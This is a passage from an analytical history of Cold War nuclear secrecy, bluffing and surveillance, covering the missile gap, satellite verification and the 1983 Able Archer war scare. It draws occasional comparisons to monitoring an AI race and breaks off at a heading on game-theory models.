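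Some senior Americans wanted to defend the monopoly by force, but this never became policy. In a memorandum of January 1946, Groves wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. In August 1950, a year after the Soviet test, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace. The administration disowned his speech, and the air force suspended the head of its war college for similar talk. NSC 68 considered a preventive attack but rejected it on the grounds that it probably would not force the Soviet Union to surrender and that many Americans would find it repugnant.

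The mistaken estimates may have helped to prevent such an attack. Officials who expected the monopoly to last until 1953 were under little pressure to use it in 1948, and by the time they learned they were wrong, the Soviet Union had a bomb. Concealment probably protected the weaker party in this case because the stronger one was overconfident.

The American lead in nuclear weapons also mattered less than people had feared or hoped, and it never gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage. The American stockpile in mid-1946 was about nine bombs. Stalin did not expect a war soon, and he made a point of not seeming intimidated. He began the Berlin blockade in 1948, while the United States was still the only nuclear power. Holloway mentions a study from a Russian weapons laboratory which found that even the thousand or so American bombs of 1953 could not have won a war against the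 Soviet Union. According to the study, the much larger arsenal of 1957, which included hydrogen bombs, could have turned the country into a radioactive desert, but by then the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs too.

Zaidi and Dafoe point out that once a country can retaliate after any first strike, more nuclear weapons add little to its security. A country that comes second can therefore reach a point where the leader's extra weapons no longer matter much. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious equivalent for AI, so a follower in AI might have more to fear than Stalin did. This is one reason to be careful when comparing the atomic bomb race to AI.

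AI would also be harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. An atmospheric nuclear test scatters debris that an aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres away, but a successful AI training run leaves no comparable trace. Satellites, earthquake sensors and air sampling eventually let each nuclear rival check on the other without sending inspectors, which eased the deadlock of 1946. Theft could also matter more with AI. The Soviet Union had the plans for a bomb years before it had the plutonium to build one, while someone who copies a finished AI model needs only enough computers to run it.

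## The missile gap: a Soviet bluff and the satellites that exposed it, 1957–1962

The Soviet government had kept quiet about its first atomic bomb in 1949, but in 1957 it began to boast of weapons it did not have. On 26 August 1957 its news agency announced the successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent in about half an hour. No defence of the time could stop one. On 4 October a rocket of the same type put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, an expected lead they called the missile gap. The US Air Force had expected the Soviet Union to have 200 missiles ready to fire in the middle of 1961, but the Soviet Union had four launchers at that time.

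### A real rocket and an imaginary arsenal

The rocket, which Western analysts called the SS-6, worked well and later launched Soviet spacecraft, but it made a poor weapon. Crews could not leave its supercooled fuel in the tanks for long, and it needed an enormous amount of equipment on the ground, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975). American analysts later worked out that around 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor.

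Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, gave the opposite impression. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and he bragged that its factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Greg Thielmann, a former American diplomat, writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that when Khrushchev's son Sergei asked his father why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles was not so important as long as the Americans believed in Soviet power. He had shown off technology in this way before. Sergei recalled in American Heritage that his father arrived at the 1955 Geneva summit in a small two-engined aircraft and saw President Eisenhower land in a giant four-engined one. When Khrushchev visited England the next year, he had his mail flown from Moscow every day in a new jet airliner that had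 not finished its test flights.

In Jervis's terms, the boasts were signals, but Sputnik was an index, since nobody could fake a satellite that radio amateurs around the world could hear. It was good evidence that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket, but not of how many such rockets Soviet factories were making. Khrushchev relied on his audience to confuse having the rocket with mass-producing it. CIA analysts made this mistake in January and June 1959, when they accepted mass production as a fact despite having little new evidence that the Soviet Union was deploying ICBMs.

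Outsiders had almost no way to check Soviet claims about missiles. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* describes a country mostly closed to foreigners, where citizens who spoke to them risked trouble with the secret police. For most of the 1950s, no Western agency had a source with access to the missile programme. Even Soviet naval commanders knew little about it, according to *On Soviet Missile Development*, *Time*'s excerpt from Khrushchev's memoirs.

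At Geneva in July 1955, Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which each country would give the other the blueprints of its military establishments and let the other's aircraft photograph its territory. Khrushchev told him that this was an espionage plot. The exchange would certainly have favored the United States, because Soviet officials could already learn a great deal about American forces from newspapers, published budgets and ordinary maps, whereas American bomber crews badly needed pictures of Soviet targets. (Moscow had feared much the same from the inspectors of the Baruch Plan.) Khrushchev also had weakness to hide. The CIA history *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* recounts that American officials later attributed an earlier scare, the "bomber gap", to a Soviet deception at an air show that same summer. Aerial photographs of Soviet airfields would have exposed such a deception.

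### Forecasts and launchers

In December 1957, analysts at the CIA (1957) judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs about a year after the first ones became operational and 500 within two or three years. The August 1958 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, gave dates of 1960 for the first 100 and 1961 or 1962 for 500. In its footnotes, the analysts warned that they had chosen these numbers arbitrarily to measure Soviet industrial capacity and were not predicting them. The newspapers did not carry this warning. The columnist Joseph Alsop published figures of 500 Soviet ICBMs against 30 American ones in 1960, and 1,500 against 130 in 1962, which were repeated in a press article called *The Growing Missile Gap*.

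From February 1960, the analysts tried to predict what the Soviet Union would probably do. They counted only missiles on launchers, because a missile without a launcher is no threat. Parkinson and Potter give many of these forecasts and the numbers analysts later established. The mid-1961 figures from the August 1960 estimate come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

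| Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960, majority | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | – | 150 | – | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | – | 200 | – | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | – | 50 | – | 200 |
| June 1961, majority | – | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
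| June 1961, Air Force | – | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | – | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| September 1961, majority | – | 10–25 (in September) | – | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | – | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |
| **Actual number** | **4** | **4** | **38** | **91** |

The majority forecast of Soviet missiles for mid-1961 was at first 35 to 50 times too high. By September 1961 the analysts could see so much more that their range for 1963 included the true number.

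### Why the services disagreed

The Air Force flew America's bombers and was building its ICBMs, so it stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat. Bird and Bird write that each service's position reflected what it believed Soviet weapons would do to its share of the defence budget. Thielmann thinks it is hard to be sure of the Air Force's motives. The Army and Navy came closest to the truth, but they competed with the Air Force for money, so their low estimates also served their own interests.

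The Air Force's intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, believed that Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority", enough to impose their will by threats or to finish the United States as a world power. He inferred the size of their missile force from that supposed goal. In the February 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, his colleagues considered whether the Soviet Union could achieve such superiority. They calculated that it would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers by mid-1961 to be very confident of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. Even then, it would face retaliation from bombers in the air, aircraft carriers and submarines. They doubted that Soviet leaders would pay for a crash programme that would gain them so little, and they saw no sign of one.

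During 1958 Soviet crews fired fewer test missiles than the analysts expected. According to the memorandum *Recent National Intelligence Estimates on Soviet ICBM Capabilities* (1959), the analysts at first moved the expected date of the first operational missiles back by six months. When the shortage of tests continued, they kept the new date, partly because they suspected that the Soviet Union had a different approach to testing. By August 1959 a panel of outside experts had learned of only 15 further tests since the previous November, when they had expected 20 to 30 in that period. They drew the more natural conclusion that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace.

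Analysts could not find the expected launch sites either. In early 1960 an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected locations and could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. CIA analysts reckoned that a force of 500 missiles might take as many as 500,000 construction workers, and they could find no trace of such an effort. In the August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the Army's intelligence chief argued that such negative evidence was significant and that rejecting it led to overestimates. The Air Force's standing reply, as the space historian Dwayne Day describes it in *Of myths and missiles*, was that American aircraft had not photographed the whole Soviet Union, so the missiles could be wherever nobody had looked.

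The strength of that reply depended on how much of the country Americans had seen. Suppose the Soviet Union had 200 launchers, the Air Force's figure for mid-1961, in 25 complexes of eight. If the complexes were scattered at random and photographs covered a tenth of the likely territory, the chance of missing all 25 would be about 7% (0.9 multiplied by itself 25 times). An officer who was already sure of Soviet intentions could still believe that this had happened. If the photographs covered half the territory, the chance would fall to about one in 33 million. Real planners do not scatter missile bases at random, so these figures understate the chance of missing every complex. Only photographs of much more of the country could end the argument.

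### What the aircraft and satellites could see

The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane that began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956, took excellent pictures of the missile test ranges. But each flight covered only a strip of a vast country and violated Soviet airspace. Soviet protests and hopes for arms control led Eisenhower to stop the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. When they resumed, the planners sent Francis Gary Powers to photograph Tyuratam and suspected missile complexes at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, among other targets. Soviet forces shot him down on 1 May 1960. Parkinson and Potter think his photographs would have shown launch facilities at both complexes. The flights over the Soviet Union ended, and the August estimate contained more disagreement than ever.

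The U-2's replacement was already being developed. Corona, a satellite that dropped its exposed film back to earth in a capsule, first succeeded in August 1960. That one mission returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights, though they were much less sharp. They could show a launch complex, but not what a factory was producing or what Khrushchev planned to order next. Earlier U-2 photographs of the test ranges helped analysts recognize Soviet launch sites in the Corona pictures.

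Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, also told the CIA and the British in the spring of 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev was making a programme that barely existed look huge. This did not settle the matter, because a colonel who volunteered reassuring news could be part of a deception. Analysts had also assumed in their forecasts that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6 missile widely, because the tests continued.

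By September 1961 the analysts believed they had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be. They knew of five confirmed or possible complexes. Again assuming random scattering, if there had been 25 complexes, covering half the territory should have revealed twelve or thirteen, and the chance of finding five or fewer would have been about one in 500. In *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), they cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The top of that range allowed for complexes they had not found. The Air Force dissented and estimated about 50.

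### The build-up that the bluff helped to justify

After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. John F. Kennedy warned in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958* that the most dangerous years would be 1960 to 1964. The director of the CIA briefed him on Soviet missiles in July 1960, during his presidential campaign, but in October Kennedy still told television viewers that the Soviet Union would be ahead in the early 1960s. Day notes that the question was still open, so Kennedy could legitimately side with the Air Force.

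Kennedy's officials changed their minds soon after taking office. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, later told WGBH that by February or March 1961 they had concluded that the gap was in America's favour. The Soviet bluff, meant to make up for weakness, had nevertheless helped persuade the United States to extend its lead. By the autumn of 1962 the United States had about 170 ICBMs and 600 B-52 bombers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ingredients of Effective Deterrence*. The Soviet Union had had 38 ICBM launchers that summer.

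It is harder to say how much Khrushchev's bluff contributed to the American build-up. The Soviet missile tests and Sputnik were real, and would have alarmed Americans even if he had said nothing. The Kennedy administration also kept enlarging the missile force after it learned there was no gap, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) rejected the broader story that Americans always exaggerated the Soviet threat and armed accordingly. He wrote that after expecting a missile gap for about three years, they underestimated Soviet deployments for much longer, and that spending on strategic forces fell from its 1956–1961 peak. The bluff probably made one American build-up earlier and larger, but it did not start an endless spiral of build-ups.

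### Gilpatric's speech and the missiles in Cuba

Khrushchev had been using his supposed missiles to press the Western powers over their position in Berlin. If Washington had kept its discovery quiet, he might have pushed harder, believing that the bluff was working. On 21 October 1961, Gilpatric told a meeting of businessmen in Virginia that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could hit back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in striking first. Kennedy and the State Department had approved the speech, according to Time's *Our Real Strength*. Gilpatric said in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986) that one purpose of the speech concerned the Soviet Union and access to Berlin, and the other concerned America's allies.

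Alsop, who had done so much to promote the missile gap, had already reported the new figures in The Washington Post four days after the September estimate. But the president had approved the speech, so it showed Khrushchev more clearly than a newspaper column could that the American government was sure of its facts. The speech did not end the Berlin crisis by itself, since Khrushchev had already dropped his deadline for a settlement on 17 October.

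In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, which was a quick way to make up for the Soviet shortage of ICBMs. In September 1961 American analysts had estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for missiles with ranges of 700 and 1,100 nautical miles. These missiles threatened Europe but could not reach the United States from Soviet soil. From Cuba, the longer-range ones could reach Washington.

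Khrushchev said his main reason for sending missiles to Cuba was to defend it. In recollections that *Time* published as *Khrushchev's Secret Tapes*, he said he expected an American invasion and believed there was too little time to build silos. He had grounds to expect one, since the United States had sponsored the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. Sergei Khrushchev, in American Heritage's *The Cuban Missile Crisis as seen from the Kremlin*, adds that Cuba had become a matter of Soviet prestige, much as West Berlin was for the Americans. After the crisis, though, Khrushchev had a reason to prefer this explanation. Kennedy had promised not to invade, so if the purpose had been to protect Cuba, the venture had succeeded.

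Protecting Cuba did not require 42 missiles with one-megaton warheads. Soviet troops stationed there openly might have deterred an invasion, while missiles could deter nobody until the Americans knew about them. In his memoirs Khrushchev also admitted that the missiles would have evened the balance of power. A historian interviewed by HistoryNet says that Khrushchev planned to reveal them in November 1962, when they were ready, and believed that Moscow could still get its way by bluffing despite its inferiority. The link to Gilpatric's speech is an inference from this motive and the timing. Khrushchev already knew he was behind, but in the autumn of 1961 his rivals knew it too and said so, which left him needing real missiles within range of the United States. Exposure was probably one cause of the decision to send them, alongside a genuine fear for Cuba.

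He also tried to hide the deployment. His security services assured him that palm trees would conceal the missiles from the air, but a U-2 photographed them in October 1962.

### When surveillance steadied the rivalry

Supporters of satellite surveillance credit it with calming the later Cold War, and the arms agreements are their best evidence. A copy of an American estimate held by The Black Vault, a document archive, puts the Soviet force on 1 October 1972 at 1,527 ICBM launchers and 516 launchers on submarines. Twelve years earlier, when the Soviet force numbered four, American agencies' estimates of it had differed by hundreds. In May 1972 the two governments agreed to freeze the number of launchers each had. Each would check on the other with its own satellites and other technical means, and each promised not to interfere with the other's or hide launchers from them. Moscow thus accepted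 much of what it had refused in 1955, but by then it had its own spy satellites and far more missiles to show.

The agreement worked because satellites could count launchers. A launch complex was large, stayed in one place and took well over a year to build, so a satellite that missed it on one pass could catch it on the next. The number of launchers was also a fair measure of strength as long as each missile carried one warhead. In the 1970s both sides deployed missiles with several independently aimed warheads, which the 1972 freeze did not limit and analysts could not count from a photograph of a closed silo. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, writes in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that by the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year, and some American projections reached 14,000 by the mid-1980s. Many Americans again feared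 for their deterrent, although they could count the silos and the United States still had more strategic warheads overall.

Surveillance can also frighten the side it exposes. According to the later *Memorandum from the Secretaries to the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1962), the Joint Chiefs told Kennedy in October 1961 that the United States had military superiority and would keep it through 1963. *The American Prospect* (1994) asked whether American officers had gone further and planned a first strike for 1963. A Soviet leader with a few dozen vulnerable launchers had reason to worry about an enemy who knew where they were. By 1972 the Soviet Union had enough missiles in silos and submarines to retaliate after any attack, so it could let the Americans count them without inviting an attack.

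## The 1983 war scare: Soviet intelligence searches for signs of a surprise attack

By the 1970s governments could count missile launchers in satellite photographs, but the photographs couldn't show whether a government had decided to fire them. In 1981 Soviet intelligence services began using spies worldwide to look for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. They called the search RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". It was still under way in November 1983, when NATO, the Western military alliance, rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were that month.

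### Why Andropov ordered the search

In March 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, announced the search in a secret speech to his officers. He returned to it in May with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, whom he would succeed in November 1982, in the audience. He told the officers that their main objective was "not to miss" the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. He also said that intelligence services start competing long before any military contest begins, and that the side that knows more about the other's preparations gains the advantage before the missiles land. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, published both speeches in 2018 from KGB files in Ukraine, and notes that Andropov had no evidence that NATO intended such a strike.

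Andropov's generation remembered the German surprise attack of 1941, and by 1981 many of them thought the balance of power was shifting against the Soviet Union. The United States was developing two very accurate missiles, the MX and the submarine-launched Trident D-5, that could destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. It also planned to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which Andropov expected to reach Soviet territory in about six minutes instead of thirty. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, reports that a group of technical advisers persuaded Andropov that the Soviet Union would keep falling behind in economic power and science.

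KGB analysts assumed that if the United States ever gained decisive overall superiority, it might attack. They used a computer program to try to measure how close that moment was. It weighed 40,000 pieces of military, economic and political data, and about 200 employees kept it up to date. The program set American power at 100 and scored Soviet power relative to it. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and would have a comfortable margin at 70. Below 40, the KGB would tell the political leadership that it could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45.

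The Advisory Board found no evidence that Soviet leaders had tied any war plans to this number, but the fear behind it had some basis. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed to achieve its wartime aims.

Andropov seems to have worried more about defeat without a war. In July 1981 he told Erich Mielke, the East German security chief, that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. He said they wanted enough superiority to put the Soviet Union in check and then declare checkmate. He added that he might be wrong.

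### A search that produced its own evidence

Andropov gave a new KGB institute only until November 1981 to work out what officers abroad should look for, and some of those officers thought the rush led to poor instructions. In February 1983 the KGB sent its stations in NATO countries a list of twenty tasks. The stations had to find out where government leaders would go in a war, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. They had to report every two weeks, even if they had learned nothing. Other instructions covered the movement of gold, jewellery and rare paintings. *The War Scare That Wasn't*, by the historian Simon Miles, describes an East German list from November 1984 that added unusually full car parks, officials leaving dinners abruptly and the mass slaughter of livestock.

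Most of these things also happen in peacetime. The final list, completed in 1986, had 292 items. Suppose each had a 1% chance of turning up in any given fortnight for innocent reasons. An average fortnight would then produce about three, and if the items were independent, only about one fortnight in nineteen would produce none. Signs this common would fill many reports but, as in the worked example of spies and false alarms, should barely change anyone's estimate of the danger.

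Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that stations had to pass on alarming information even if they did not believe it. None of the London officers who worked on RYAN thought an attack was near, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. The station still sent alarmist reports about Western military preparations to satisfy Moscow's demands, and Gordievsky said that these reports reinforced the fears at headquarters. Officers risked little by reporting a false sign, but missing a real one could have ended their careers and led to their country's destruction.

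Miles objects that RYAN in 1983 was mostly a research project on using computers to analyse intelligence. He quotes Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, who told his East German counterpart Markus Wolf that October that the central decisions had not yet been made. The National Security Archive quotes Kryuchkov's talks with Wolf that month to show the opposite, because Kryuchkov also said that some officers abroad were already reporting every two weeks. Both points can be true, because the KGB was collecting signs before it had a reliable way to judge them. Wolf, who later called RYAN a waste of time, worried in 1984 about false indicators and wanted constant checks on whether a crisis existed.

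### Probes, speeches and a missile shield

Meanwhile, the United States was trying to make the Soviet Union feel vulnerable. From early in Ronald Reagan's presidency, American warships sailed close to Soviet waters and launched aircraft that flew towards Soviet airspace and turned back at the last minute. A secret history by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, states that these actions "were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did".

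In the spring of 1983, three US Navy carrier groups with 40 ships practised all-out war against Soviet forces in the Pacific. Navy aircraft made a mock bombing run over a Soviet military site on the island of Zeleny. When Moscow protested, the State Department answered that the United States did not regard the island as Soviet territory. Someone looking for signs of an attack cannot tell a fleet rehearsing one from a fleet about to carry one out until the aircraft turn back.

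Andropov ordered his forces to shoot down any further aircraft that crossed the border. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people on board. Kryuchkov told Mielke that everything had pointed to a spy plane. The NSA history says the earlier probes help explain the shootdown, because after April Soviet commanders would not consider letting another intrusion pass.

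The Nuclear Museum attributes Soviet fear partly to Reagan's speech of 8 March 1983, which called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and to his announcement two weeks later of the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against missiles. Soviet planners considered the shield together with the MX and D-5 missiles, which could destroy most of the Soviet force on the ground and leave only a few missiles for the shield to stop. Andropov said publicly that the plan might appeal to a layman, but that America was really acquiring the ability to strike first.

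Secrecy can undermine a reassuring statement, as it did with the Pershing II missile. The United States announced a range of 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany, but kept the true figure secret. The Soviets had no hard-to-fake evidence to check the announcement against, and their specialists assumed a range of 2,500 kilometres, which was enough to reach Moscow. Vitalii Kataev, a defence adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, reasoned that since the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow.

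American officials knew they were not planning an attack and had trouble believing that anyone could think they were. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser from October 1983, told the Advisory Board that he found it hard to believe the Soviet fear was real because he knew how preposterous it was. Jervis had described the same error, in which leaders fail to see how threatening their own actions look.

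### The exercise and the Soviet alert

Able Archer 83 came at the end of Autumn Forge, a yearly series of NATO manoeuvres that involved some 300,000 people in 1983. Able Archer was mainly an exercise for headquarters staff, so it moved few forces. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) recounts its scenario, in which fighting between the superpowers' proxies in the Middle East leads to Soviet invasions of Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. Soviet troops then attack West Germany with chemical weapons. NATO responds with nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe and, when these fail to stop the advance, with an all-out attack.

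Popular accounts such as Fandom's *Able Archer 83* list several new features that year: a new format for coded messages, periods of radio silence, a simulated move to the highest American alert level and the participation of heads of government. The last is doubtful. Margaret Thatcher's diary for the week is full of other meetings, and she spent two days in Bonn. According to Miles, the White House kept Reagan and other senior figures out to make clear that this was only a rehearsal. His source is a 1989 interview with McFarlane, but McFarlane told the Advisory Board around the same time that he could not remember hearing anything about the exercise. Rehearsing nuclear release was not new, since East European intelligence officers had watched NATO practise it in 1980 and 1981.

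The Soviet reaction was more unusual. The best account is a 1989 memorandum by Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who was intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe in 1983. From the evening of 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany were on heightened alert. Their command posts operated round the clock, and each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If the order applied to every regiment, it covered at least 108 aircraft. One squadron asked to leave off its jamming equipment because of a weight problem, and Perroots's analysts concluded that it was loading weapons it had never carried before. The NSA later reported that Soviet air units in Poland had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

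Accounts differ on how far the alert spread. The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* describes higher readiness throughout the Soviet forces. The CIA told Perroots that no strategic forces beyond those air units adopted such a posture, and Sergei Akhromeyev, then deputy chief of the Soviet General Staff, denied that there was a general alert. But Viktor Yesin, an officer in the Soviet missile forces, recalled that his own and other nuclear units went on combat alert and received updates on the exercise every six to eight hours.

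### What American intelligence noticed

Perroots saw the first report on 5 November. His commander, General Billy Minter, asked whether American aircraft should also move to higher readiness. Perroots advised waiting because he thought the evidence was too weak. He did not hear about the units in Poland until December. Soviet aircraft in the region had also stopped flying, but this drew no attention at first because a weekend and the 7 November holiday seemed to explain it. The warning system raised its single indicator about a week late, when photographs showed armed fighters at a base in East Germany.

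Perroots later wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known the full extent of the Soviet alert at the time. More intelligence might therefore have made the week more dangerous. An officer who saw the whole alert might have armed his own aircraft, and the Soviets might have taken this as preparation for an attack, since the KGB had warned its stations that a real attack could come disguised as an exercise.

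In May and August 1984, American intelligence estimates concluded that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict and that their talk of war was mainly propaganda. The analysts argued that they would have detected more preparations if the fear had been real. The Advisory Board found that the analysts had assumed that units they had no information about were not on alert. During the missile gap, the Air Force had made the opposite mistake by assuming that missiles might be wherever nobody had looked.

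In June, between the two estimates, William Casey, the director of the CIA, sent Reagan a memorandum that used a better test, separating Soviet acts that might be bluster from those that placed a heavy burden on the country. The Soviet Union had called up more reservists, kept soldiers in service longer, withheld army trucks from the harvest and switched tractor factories to making tanks. A government that merely wanted to frighten Western voters would have had little reason to do all this. Reagan called the memorandum "really scary". But these measures showed only that Soviet leaders took the risk of war seriously. The extra tanks were weak evidence that anyone expected an attack within weeks, because they would also be useful in a long rivalry.

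The Advisory Board reopened the matter after Perroots complained in 1989. It read hundreds of documents, carried out more than 75 interviews and concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations "on a hair trigger". It also criticised the analysts for not setting out each plausible explanation of Soviet behaviour, with its probability and the harm that could result from wrongly rejecting it. Propaganda might have been the most likely explanation in 1984, but ignoring a real fear would have been by far the most harmful mistake. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie expect leaders who plan for the worst to hurry, but here the worst case was a frightened opponent, and planning for it would have meant more restraint.

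### How close was war?

Gordievsky was the first to tell the public about the danger. He said that on 8 or 9 November 1983 the KGB sent its stations an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases, and he believed that Moscow feared the countdown to a nuclear strike had begun. In *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study, Fischer (1997) relied on Gordievsky's published testimony for the Soviet reaction to Able Archer, but pointed out that nobody had found documents to support his specific claims about it. The telegram has never turned up. Akhromeyev dismissed the story as a falsification meant to improve Gordievsky's standing in the West.

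Miles bases his case mainly on East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet documents and on interviews with former Soviet officials. An East German briefing written before the exercise described its script accurately and explained that it did not reflect NATO's view of the real situation. The Czechoslovak report covered Able Archer in barely more than a page. The Politburo, the committee that ruled the Soviet Union, had held an emergency meeting after the airliner disaster, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic business. When a Soviet satellite gave a false warning of an American missile launch on 26 September, the duty officer dismissed it and the General Staff accepted his judgement at once. They would probably have been slower to do so if they had expected an attack.

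The National Security Archive replies that Andropov was governing from his hospital bed, so the Politburo's minutes leave out the most important conversations. Miles answers that Andropov's guards remembered no emergency visits, and that many of the people who would have been at his bedside later denied there was a war scare. Some of those denials are weaker than they seem. Akhromeyev, for example, did not recognise the name "Able Archer" in 1990, but he remembered Autumn Forge, the larger series it belonged to, as one of the most dangerous NATO exercises.

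The Archive also cites Dmitry Ustinov, the Soviet defence minister, who wrote in *Pravda*, the party newspaper, on 19 November that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from real preparations for an attack. This could have been propaganda, since it appeared during a campaign against the new American missiles. But a confidential General Staff journal repeated his warning in February 1984, and that is harder to dismiss because foreigners were not supposed to read it.

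The most important newer release is the Perroots memorandum, which the State Department printed in 2021 and the National Security Archive reproduces. Miles had argued that claims of a near-war all rest, directly or indirectly, on Gordievsky. But Perroots wrote that Gordievsky knew nothing about the military alert, which the Americans had detected through their own intercepts. The alert is therefore evidence, independent of Gordievsky, that Soviet commanders were worried.

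The alert does not show that the Soviets expected an attack. According to Miles, it ended on 9 November, the day the exercise's scenario turned nuclear, when anyone who feared a disguised attack should have been most watchful. That end date is uncertain, because the title of the NSA report on the units in Poland includes the dates 2–11 November, which could refer to the alert or to the exercise. In a letter reprinted as Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), Nate Jones of the National Security Archive disputes that the exercise ran from 2 to 11 November, so these may be the dates of the alert.

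Yesin's recollection fits most of the evidence. He said that Soviet officers knew NATO was holding an exercise but could not completely rule out a strike. They took precautions against an attack they thought unlikely. The National Security Archive (2015) declared the war scare real when it obtained the Advisory Board's report, but conceded in its 2018 collection that there is no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent. The remaining danger was that precautions by one side would provoke precautions by the other.

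The two camps disagree less about the longer term. Miles accepts that Soviet leaders feared an era of American superiority, and shows that Warsaw Pact defence ministers discussed little else that autumn. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's staff, thought in January 1984 that Soviet leaders were very nervous about a decisive shift in military power over the next five to ten years, but not very nervous about an immediate clash.

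### Spies as a source of reassurance

Gordievsky's reports to Britain about Moscow's fears are often cited as a case of spying that made both sides safer. The British government took the warning seriously in early 1984, and its ambassador raised the matter with the State Department. An American official prepared a sceptical briefing meant, in his words, to "discourage the British". Some Americans suspected that London was using the story to soften Reagan's language and delay the new missiles.

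Reagan may have been more receptive. On 18 November 1983 he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about being attacked that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended to attack. According to the National Security Archive, he also thought the Soviets might be scared of the United States and wanted to explore this face to face. In January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech.

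McFarlane denied in 1988 that Gordievsky had caused the change. He recalled discussing the reports with Reagan several times, but said the president thought the Soviets were either paranoid, which Washington could not let bother it, or faking fear to sway the West. He also said that Reagan had always planned to build up American strength first and negotiate later. McFarlane had helped run that policy and had reason to present it as planned, and the diary suggests that Reagan took the fear more seriously than McFarlane acknowledged. Gordievsky's reports may have softened American conduct, but nobody has shown that they did. The need to protect him as a source also limited their use. More than a year after he escaped to Britain in 1985, many senior officials who dealt with the Soviet Union still did not know what he had reported.

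There is better evidence that the Soviet side was reassured. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters in Brussels, reported during Able Archer that he saw no sign of preparations for war. Soviet officers also listened to a test signal that NATO sent every hour over the circuits it would use to order a nuclear launch, and they believed they would recognise a real order. NATO would have had to send that order before firing its missiles, so the officers could learn far more from its absence than from the state of the blood banks.

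## Game-theory models and simulated crises in which players hide, spy and bluff

In 1983 American leaders knew they were not planning an attack, but they could not have proved it to Moscow by saying so. Game theory lets researchers study a simplified version of this kind of problem. In a model, they specify what each player knows and wants, then work out what sensible players would do. They can change what the players know and see whether the danger rises or falls. In simulated crises, people or AI systems make the choices instead, and they sometimes do things that no model predicted.

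### Why rivals might fight a war that neither wants

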